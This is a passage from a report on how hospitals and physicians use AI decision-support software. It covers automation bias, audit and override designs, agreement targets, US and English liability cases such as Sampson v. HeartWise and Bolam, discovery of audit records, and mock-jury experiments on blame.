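It is less certain that this protects patients. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and both worked better than conventional resources. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned more correct judgements than incorrect ones. Committing to an answer may also make a physician less willing to change it. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first, and they rejected the model's correct answer in more than a third of the cases where they needed it.

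Recording every decision twice would also irritate staff and take time they don't have. A random sample is enough for auditing. In, say, one visit in 20, the clinic could hide the software's dose until the physician has entered their own. AI Consult provides the same information without extra work for staff, because it responds to what the officer has already written and the log keeps both the first and final versions.

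Another option is to require physicians to give a reason when they override the machine's advice, which could reveal facts missing from the record. If ten physicians in a month write that the patient has just started an antibiotic, someone should check the link to the pharmacy. None of the trials described here randomised physicians to give reasons or not, so the effect on their decisions is unknown.

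If a physician can accept 5.5 mg with one click but has to type an explanation to keep 5 mg, she will sometimes accept because it's easier, especially when she is tired and has a full waiting room. She may also worry about how jurors would view a written disagreement if the patient came to harm. The hospital can reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances, and by offering a short list of reasons that includes "patient declined" and "information missing from the record". It should require a reason for every override only where the alerts are serious and usually right. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so with 20% of visits left in red, even that rule would produce about 200 explanations a day to read.

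A third approach is to help physicians judge when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). All received ChatGPT's recommendations for six diagnostic cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, and half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

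### Coaching and targets

Coaching individuals has the best support, though none of it comes from a trial that randomised coaching itself. Penda's approach resembles the kind of feedback that worked best in Cochrane's review. Among the tenth of officers who left the fewest alerts unresolved, the unresolved rate fell from 20% to zero. But the rate among officers who ignored the most alerts rose again towards the end, so a ranking may do little for those who need help most. One of the study's leaders told TIME that Penda now wants to give officers feedback by subject, such as praise for obstetrics and further reading in paediatrics, which would probably teach them more than being told their decile.

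Coaching turns into pressure when the hospital rewards physicians simply for agreeing with the machine. Suppose the hospital's managers in the worked example decide that 84% agreement is too low and set a target of 90%. Physicians who followed all 80 right recommendations and rejected all 20 wrong ones would miss that target, because they would agree only 80% of the time.

The real physicians can reach 90% by giving up 6 of their 16 overrides. Half of their overrides are justified, so if they choose the 6 indiscriminately, they will accept 3 more right recommendations and 3 more wrong ones. The managers' chart will show an improvement, but the number of patients who get the right treatment will stay at 80, and the physicians will catch 5 of the software's 20 errors instead of 8.

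A better target would measure whether physicians responded to a serious alert, leaving them free to decide how. The hospital could require an answer to every red alert before the patient leaves and have reviewers who don't know the physician's identity judge a sample of the answers, including acceptances. The reviewers would credit a physician for a well-founded refusal and fault her for accepting a wrong dose.

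By this standard, Penda's ranking was risky, but pushing officers towards the software's advice probably did more good than harm, because the later trial's panel found few refusals justified. The risk was that the left-in-red rate counts justified refusals against officers, so an officer who wants a rate of zero has to follow the advice every time, even when the software is wrong about the injections. The same ranking in Seoul would have pushed physicians to follow hundreds of irrelevant alerts. The balance at Penda could also change with the next version of the model, so Penda would need to have physicians review a new sample of refusals after every update before it ranked officers again.

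## Court decisions on AI harm and on access to audit records

A physician may have to defend in court how she responded to the software's advice, and the hospital may have to defend the targets it set for her. Judges have decided few such cases. Stanford HAI's brief on liability summarises the main survey, published in 2024 by Stanford's Michelle Mello and Neel Guha. They reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 were unrelated to healthcare, and few concerned AI.

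A review of court decisions shows what patients have argued and where their arguments failed, but it can't show how often software hurts patients. It includes only cases in which a judge wrote an opinion, so it misses most claims that settle early and every injury that nobody traced to software.

### What patients have sued over

Some patients blamed software that manages care or resources. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software handled administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice. Other cases involved software inside a device. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, which then delivered a lethal dose of morphine. In the cases most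 like the warfarin clinic, a physician consulted software before making a decision about a patient.

Plaintiffs struggled when they could show only that the software had produced an error. Courts also wanted them to show how and why the error happened, which is hard when the software is a model that even its developers can't fully explain.

A patient who sues the physician will find it hard to prove that the physician should have known the output was unreliable for that patient, because models work better for some groups of patients than for others. A subgroup audit could make this easier to prove. The hip-fracture audit, for example, found that the software was wrong half the time for patients with abnormal bones or joints. If a hospital had told a physician about this finding, she could not easily argue that the next such error was unforeseeable.

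Mello and Guha also found that courts don't appear to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about an infusion pump could therefore influence a case about a language model, although pumps and language models fail in very different ways.

### Claims against software makers

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a claim against a software maker survived. According to Stanford HAI, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective user interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The plaintiffs could point to a feature of the screen and explain how it misled physicians. A patient harmed by a dosing model would find it much harder to explain what went wrong, unless the hospital had kept the model's inputs and could rerun the case with one of them changed.

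Other claims have had mixed results. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which a court dismissed a patient's claims against the maker of a surgical robot because he could not show how the robot's error messages and failure had caused his injuries. Another court approved a jury's award against a developer whose software caused a catheter to keep destroying heart tissue. In a case outside medicine, a court dismissed design-defect claims because it did not consider algorithms to be products.

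Recent rulings have been mostly procedural. In July 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some claims against the maker of a surgical navigation robot but allowed the patient to amend his complaint, according to *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026). The patient had not cited the state's product liability statute, but the judge held that this omission did not defeat his claims. The most informative rulings of 2026 concern which documents companies must hand over, not whether AI harmed anyone.

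### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died eight months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which used a heart-screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise.

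*Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, describes how the programme worked. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the software. The software marked each result as normal or abnormal using fixed protocols. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

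Sampson's report placed the measurements from his heart ultrasound in the normal range. It also listed his electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal, but this was Saylor's interpretation, not the software's. Saylor reviewed the report and later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died.

A nurse practitioner reviewed the results with Sampson in September and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. His mother testified that when he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy attributed the death to an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

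His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud in how HeartWise had advertised the programme. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial. The state Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment on 26 May 2023. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* also summarises the decision.

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
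| HeartWise | Claim failed, because interpreting the results was the doctors' responsibility | Claim revived, because there was evidence that the company's website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Isaac Health | Claim revived, because the clinic had never asked the trial court to rule on it | Claim failed, because Sampson was already at his appointment when he saw the advertising there |
| Nixon and Saylor | Claim revived, for the same reason as the claim against the clinic | No claim |

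The licence helped HeartWise because, under clause 2.4, Isaac Health "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols, and Alicia Sampson had not alleged a failure in either. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint did not include this claim and her experts did not support it. The errors she did allege were errors of medical care, which fall under Alabama's malpractice statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

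Such a clause therefore may not always protect a developer. The court agreed that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. A plaintiff with evidence that the protocols were wrong would have a stronger case, and that evidence would probably have to come from the developer's or the clinic's test records.

The decision is also weaker authority on physicians who follow faulty software than Stanford HAI's description may suggest. The court revived the negligence claim on a procedural ground and did not consider whether the doctors had been careless. Stanford HAI describes the case as proceeding on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised an erroneous recommendation or reached the right decision independently.

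The software may not have made a mistake. Alicia Sampson's own cardiology expert testified that the programme was designed for people in their fifties, and that Isaac Health should never have put her husband through it. He said he was not criticising HeartWise. An audit that compared the software's output with its protocols might have found nothing wrong. The auditors would also have had to ask which patients the programme was meant for. The panel in Birmingham looked at a similar question when it traced two missed melanomas to the decision to accept unsuitable patients.

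### When a hospital is negligent in its own right

The revived negligence claim against Isaac Health was vicarious. Two older American cases explain when a hospital is directly negligent.

In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old broke his leg playing football, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a cast. The patient's toes became swollen and dark, then eventually cold, and surgeons at another hospital had to amputate the leg below the knee. The first hospital argued that the treatment was the doctor's responsibility. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital. It held that jurors could reasonably find that the hospital had too few trained nurses to recognise the problem, or that it should have required a consultation.

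The court also allowed jurors to consider the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and accreditation standards. These documents helped show what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but they did not settle what it should have done. A hospital's AI policy could serve the same purpose. If the policy requires a monthly review of 80 recommendations and the hospital has not done one since March, a patient's lawyer will want to use the policy as evidence.

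*Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991) concerned a woman on warfarin who went to hospital after a car accident and suffered a bleed in the brain. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital has four duties of its own:

- to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate facilities and equipment
- to select and retain only competent physicians
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
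- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies.

The patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Not every state recognises this form of liability.

Neither case involved AI, but the duties are broad enough to cover much of what a hospital does with it. Maliha and colleagues note that health systems already have a well-defined duty to provide safe equipment and train employees to use it. Hospitals can also be liable for negligent credentialing if they fail to vet a physician properly, and some legal experts would extend that liability to hospitals that fail to vet an AI system. Maliha and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for high blood pressure and was trained mostly on young, healthy people. A hospital that used it for elderly patients, who may need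 different thresholds, could be liable for the resulting injuries.

| Proposition | Status in US law |
| --- | --- |
| A hospital is liable when an employed physician negligently follows or rejects AI advice | Settled, as ordinary vicarious liability |
| A hospital must provide safe equipment and train staff to use it | Settled as a general duty, but largely untested for software that gives advice |
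| A hospital must vet its physicians | Settled in states that recognise the claim |
| A hospital must vet an AI system before using it | Extrapolation from the duties on equipment and credentialing |
| A hospital must keep monitoring an AI system | Extrapolation from the duties to maintain equipment and oversee care |
| A hospital must review how physicians respond to AI advice | Extrapolation from the duty to oversee care |

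The argument for a duty to vet is strong, because it would be odd to require a hospital to check that an infusion pump delivers the right dose but not that its software recommends one. Monitoring is more difficult because a court would have to decide how much is enough. Maliha and colleagues call it a "formidable challenge" to write a negligence standard that sets how often algorithm makers must retest a system that keeps learning. Hospitals face the same uncertainty with simpler systems, since a clinic can't determine from *Darling* or *Thompson* whether to review 20 recommendations a week or 20 a year.

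### Following or rejecting advice under *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

English courts use two tests to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Under the first, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had used neither a muscle relaxant nor restraints. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the defendants won.

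*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to arrange for a breathing tube. The defendants won again, but the House of Lords said that medical opinion supporting a doctor's conduct must have a logical basis. A court can therefore find a doctor negligent even if other doctors would have done the same.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to diagnostic software that outperforms the average doctor. Berz argues that accuracy alone cannot oblige a doctor to follow the software's advice, because the software may not be better than the doctor in question or may do badly on the kind of patient being treated. To show that rejecting the advice was negligent, the patient would need evidence that the software's superiority was decisive in their case, and such evidence is rarely available.

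Under Berz's proposal, a doctor may have to justify rejecting an AI system's advice if three conditions hold. The system must be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service, must have endorsed it. And the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made its recommendation. She could justify a refusal by showing, for example, that the patient was unlike those the system was designed for, but not by citing general unease about the technology.

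A doctor who follows an endorsed system's advice has a strong defence against a negligence claim, but she can still be negligent if, for example, she used the system for a purpose its developer never intended, ignored a limitation in the manual, or accepted an output that contradicted the patient's history or test results. Berz thinks the doctor may also have a duty to investigate further when a mistake could be grave and the software gives no intelligible reason for its advice.

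*Bolam* was itself about treatment, so the tests can be applied to the man at the warfarin clinic. Suppose the physician follows the advice to prescribe 5.5 mg, and the patient bleeds because of the co-trimoxazole. If she never asked him about new drugs, she would need responsible physicians to testify that they would have raised the dose without asking, and a court could still reject their opinion as illogical.

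Now suppose there is no antibiotic, she keeps him on 5 mg and he has a stroke. She has a good defence if a responsible body of physicians would have retested him in a week before changing the dose, or if he refused the increase after she explained the risk. Her defence is poor if she dismissed the recommendation without checking his earlier readings or arranging another test.

American courts generally compare a physician's conduct with what other specialists would have done. Maliha and colleagues conclude that physicians must apply the standard of care independently, regardless of an algorithm's recommendation. They infer this partly from cases about other unreliable sources. Courts have allowed claims against professionals who relied on an intake form that was too limited to collect a complete history, and have been reluctant to let physicians shift blame to drug companies that gave inadequate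 warnings. A physician is therefore unlikely to escape liability just by showing that she followed the software's recommendation, although mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors may take it into account.

Berz's third condition has the weakest support as a safeguard. In Nagendran and colleagues' intensive-care experiment, adding an explanation barely changed how far doctors moved their doses towards the AI's recommendation. An explanation may help a doctor justify her decision in court without helping her notice a dangerous dose. Berz accepts that such tools can overwhelm doctors as well as help them. The hospital's own error rate for similar patients would be a better reason to expect a doctor to defer, and the hospital needs an audit to measure it.

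An audit could also stop doctors from using *Bolam* to defend a mistake that many of them make. Berz expects that once doctors generally accept a system as reliable, following it will count as evidence of responsible practice. But they may follow it because of automation bias. If an audit showed that a hospital's physicians had missed 12 of the software's 20 errors, a patient could cite the audit under *Bolitho* to argue that accepting the advice without checking was illogical, however common it was.

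### Which audit records stay private

In US federal court, a party can obtain any relevant information that is not privileged, provided the request is proportionate to the case. The information does not have to be admissible at trial. State rules are often similar, so access to a hospital's audit depends largely on whether the audit is privileged.

Peer-review privilege protects certain internal reviews of the quality of care from use in lawsuits. In an early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to give a patient's estate the minutes of staff review meetings. The court reasoned that physicians would not criticise one another's work candidly if their words could appear in a malpractice suit. State legislatures have since passed peer-review laws, which differ in the committees and documents they cover and the exceptions they make. Florida's constitution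 gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents. Federal courts have often refused to apply the privilege to claims under federal law.

These laws were written for bodies such as a committee of physicians that meets to discuss a colleague's overrides. They may not cover a data scientist's monthly checks of a dosing model's accuracy, especially if the report goes to the IT department. The privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a patient can still obtain his own chart and question the physician under oath about what she saw on the screen.

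The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a second kind of protection, which applies in both state and federal courts. It encourages hospitals to report safety information voluntarily to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses reports from many providers. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and reports to it, and the deliberations of the hospital's own system for collecting and evaluating this information.

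The Act's privilege doesn't cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or other original patient or provider records. It also doesn't cover information that exists separately from the hospital's reporting system. A hospital therefore can't protect a log by sending a copy to the patient safety organisation, because the original remains unprivileged even if the copy is privileged.

Records that a hospital must keep for another purpose may also lose protection. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law required the hospital to create. By the same reasoning, a law requiring hospitals to audit their AI systems could remove federal protection from the audit reports.

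The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the warfarin clinic. The answers could change with the state and with how the hospital organises its reviews.

| Record | Likely position in a US lawsuit |
| --- | --- |
| The recommendation, the prescribed dose and the reason for an override, as entered in the chart | The patient can obtain them as part of his medical record |
| The automatic log of inputs, software version and outputs | Probably available, because the software creates it in ordinary operation |
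| Monthly error rates that staff prepare to manage the software contract | Probably available as an ordinary business record |
| The local validation report that managers used when deciding to buy the software | Probably available for the same reason |
| A peer-review committee's discussion of one physician's overrides | Usually privileged under state law |
| An analysis prepared for a patient safety organisation and reported to it | Usually privileged under the federal Act, unless another law required the hospital to create it |

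Having a lawyer commission the audit does not reliably protect its records from disclosure. American courts protect material that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but a clinic's monthly software review may not qualify because its purpose is to run the clinic.

Privilege can also make a good audit difficult for the hospital to use in its own defence. Under the federal Act, for example, the hospital may need permission from every provider identified in the material before disclosing it. A hospital has to decide how to organise its reviews before it knows whether the results will be favourable.

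### The TruDi and nH Predict documents

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are in relation to nearby tissue, so it is only loosely comparable to software that recommends treatment. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced AI functions that help identify anatomy and suggest a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued over injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and the strokes that followed. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* reports that Acclarent denies the allegations. Its parent company says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury.

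Ralph sought evidence before she sued, to find out whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the device was to blame (Texas Court of Appeals, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The trial court granted her request, but the appeals court directed it to vacate its order in the 2024 decision. Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, describes the 2023 request as an early hint that lawsuits over medical AI were spreading from insurers to healthcare providers and life science companies.

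Acclarent was less successful in a later dispute, when a Texas appeals court refused its petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit on 21 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court did not find that the technology had caused an injury. Judges may also prefer the parties to settle such disputes themselves. Mealey's' *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth urged this in February 2026 in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools.

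The lawsuits also show how a company's internal targets can become evidence against it. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. A hospital creates a similar record when it sets an alarm to sound if 10% of doses are wrong. A lawyer could present that record as proof that the hospital tolerated errors, although choosing a threshold in advance is good practice and every alternative also allows some errors.

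The ruling in the nH Predict case is more detailed, but it concerns an insurer. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm instead of physicians' judgement to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. A federal judge allowed contract claims to proceed because the insurer's documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that analysed or discussed the nH Predict algorithm, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*. The order included records of how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board had overseen the algorithm, and the names of the board's members. UnitedHealth also had to disclose the algorithm's development goals, including whether its designers had meant it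 to replace physicians' decisions.

The judge refused some requests, so UnitedHealth did not have to produce nH Predict's source code, data and rules, the medical guidelines behind it, or internal investigations of the company's other algorithms. The patients' lawyers can read what the company's reviewers thought of nH Predict, but they may not be able to rerun a patient's case on it.

The order is a warning to any hospital with an AI committee, but it doesn't decide whether such a committee's records are privileged. UnitedHealth argued that the board's records were irrelevant, and the judge disagreed. The order mentions no claim of privilege over them. A hospital could make that claim if its committee qualified for protection under a state's peer-review law.

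The judge also ordered disclosure of performance evaluations, pay information and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after a hospital stay. If a hospital rewards physicians for agreeing with its software, an injured patient's lawyer has an obvious reason to request similar records. Evidence of targets that discourage physicians from disagreeing with the software could then help the patient's case.

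Complying with such an order takes a lot of work. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the court gave UnitedHealth until that date to produce tens of thousands of documents. The case had still not reached trial on 1 September 2026, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the patients' deadline to disclose their experts.

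### Whether exposure deters audits

The argument that disclosure deters audits applies to software the reasoning that the *Bredice* court accepted. If an audit finds a fault the hospital didn't know about, the record can later be used to show that the hospital knew. Reviewers may also have written that a physician was careless or the software was dangerous, and a lawyer can read those words to a jury out of context. A cautious hospital might therefore audit less or ask its reviewers to put nothing in writing.

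But avoiding audits may not protect a hospital from liability, because under *Thompson* it is enough that the hospital should have known about the problem. Suppose the connection between the pharmacy and the dosing software fails in January, and the man on co-trimoxazole bleeds in May. A hospital that found the fault in January and repaired it within a week would probably have prevented the bleed. One that found it and did nothing is in the worst position, because its own report proves that it knew. A hospital that never looked can say it didn't know, but the patient will argue that any reasonable hospital would have checked.

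Missing records can also hurt a defendant. Berz discusses *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an English case in which the court viewed an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to draw an inference against the defendant from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that deletes its software's logs therefore takes a greater risk if it has a duty to keep them, as hospitals using high-risk systems do under the EU's AI Act.

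AI logs make it harder for a hospital to remain ignorant of errors. A peer-review report may be the only careful assessment of what a physician did in an ordinary consultation, but when AI is involved, the software may also have recorded what it received and recommended. The patient's expert could compare that log with the pharmacy's records and discover that the antibiotic was missing, even if the hospital had never audited anything.

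American courts generally don't allow a patient to use a repair made after an injury as proof that the hospital was negligent before it. A hospital can therefore fix the pharmacy link with less fear that the repair will be treated as an admission of negligence, although the rule may not protect the report that led to the repair.

The disagreement depends on whether auditing prevents enough injuries to offset the help its records give patients who seek compensation. Suppose, hypothetically, that wrong doses injure six patients a year and each has a 20% chance of winning compensation. The hospital can expect to pay 1.2 claims a year. It then starts auditing and repairs what it finds. Injuries fall to three a year, but the audit records raise each patient's chance of winning to 30%, so the expected number of paid claims falls to 0.9. The records would have to raise that chance above 40% before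 the hospital paid more claims than before. If the hospital audits but repairs nothing, injuries stay at six and it can expect to pay 1.8 claims.

The fear of disclosure is therefore most reasonable at a hospital that expects to find problems it can't afford to fix, which is a particular concern for small hospitals. A hospital that can act on the results has a weak argument for avoiding audits, even without considering the three patients it would spare.

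Such a hospital can still protect candid discussion. It could keep the logs, error rates and repair dates as ordinary records that it is prepared to show a jury, and leave judgements about individual physicians to a properly constituted peer-review committee. The patient's lawyer could then establish that the pharmacy link had failed and how long the hospital took to repair it, but probably could not obtain the committee's debate about whether the physician should have noticed the failure.

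## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

Very few juries have decided a case about AI advice, so researchers have put invented cases to members of the public. Each participant reads a short account of an injury and judges the physician or the hospital. The researchers randomly vary one or two details, such as whether the physician followed the software's advice, and compare the answers across versions.

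### A harmful dose of chemotherapy

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) reports the experiment closest to the warfarin clinic, which is about choosing a dose. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 answers after exclusions, mainly for failed comprehension checks. Results were similar with everyone included. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

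Members of the same group repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 1,202 US adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults. A higher rating means less blame. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

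| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

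In 2020, participants rated a physician 1.22 points higher when the AI supported the dose she gave, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by 0.68 points. Legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would expose physicians to more liability, because malpractice law favours standard care. The participants did favour standard care, but they gave more weight to whether the physician had agreed with the AI.

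Among US adults in 2023, the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29 points. The pattern held, but physicians today can expect less protection from following AI than the 2020 figures suggest. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, US adults in 2023 rated physicians about the same whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice. German physicians were the most lenient group, and they rated following the AI's non-standard advice as highly as following its standard advice.

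In both experiments the patient always came to harm, so a participant who read that the physician had rejected the AI's advice could infer that the advice had been right. The ratings therefore combine blame for disagreeing with the AI and blame for being wrong. A physician who rejects bad advice and spares the patient an injury will rarely face a jury.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

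In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues used two imaging cases to test how mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case (652 participants) and lung cancer in the other (682). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes five versions of each case. One version had no AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

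| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed a radiologist more often if she missed something the AI had found than if she had never used AI. The difference was 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. It helped her little if the AI had made the same mistake, unless participants also learned how rarely it made such mistakes.

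Disclosing the error rate greatly reduced blame in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, blame fell by only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until someone tells them it makes errors. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same information reduced blame so much less for the radiologist who missed a cancer.

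The 50% figure is a false discovery rate, the share of the AI's warnings that are false alarms, not its overall error rate. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a brain bleed. The AI flags 82 scans, 41 with a bleed and 41 without. It clears the other 918, including 9 with a bleed. Half of its warnings and about 1% of its all-clears are wrong, as in the experiment, but it classifies 950 of the 1,000 scans correctly.

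A patient's lawyer could use the same numbers to argue the opposite. The patient had a 5% chance of a bleed before the AI's warning and a 50% chance after it. A careful radiologist would look very hard at a scan with even odds of a bleed, so a 50% false discovery rate makes a radiologist's disagreement with the AI understandable but is a poor reason to dismiss the warning. Participants saw the false discovery rate but didn't hear this argument, which a real jury probably would.

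### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes the experiment. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

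In one version the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other she read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. She reached the same wrong conclusion each time. Among participants given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) said she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the double-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

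AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist in this case had rejected the AI's finding, so she was not deferring to it. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care, or that a bleed she missed twice must have been hard to see. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

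The experiment also changed both the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's result. Jurors might have given the same credit to a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the result. This matters to hospitals because asking for a second look is easier than hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has reached a conclusion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading helps the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

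### Blame that falls on the hospital

The defendants in these cases were all radiologists or oncologists. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked instead how people would react to the hospital. In their first experiment, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, read about an injury that involved a physician, an AI system or both. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 when a physician had acted alone, 5.10 when a physician had worked with AI and 5.80 when AI had acted alone. Their stated likelihood of complaining or taking legal action rose in the same order.

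The second experiment, with 602 people, mostly in the UK and the US, compared three ways of working with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains the differences. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight from the physician. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an answer and the physician reviews it or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes her own assessment and works the AI's input into it.

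| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Interactive collaboration reduced responsibility and complaints to about the level for a physician working alone. The fall in the likelihood of legal action was less certain (p = 0.068 compared with AI alone). Sequential collaboration made no clear difference. This is bad news for hospitals because most decision-support systems, including the warfarin clinic's, are sequential.

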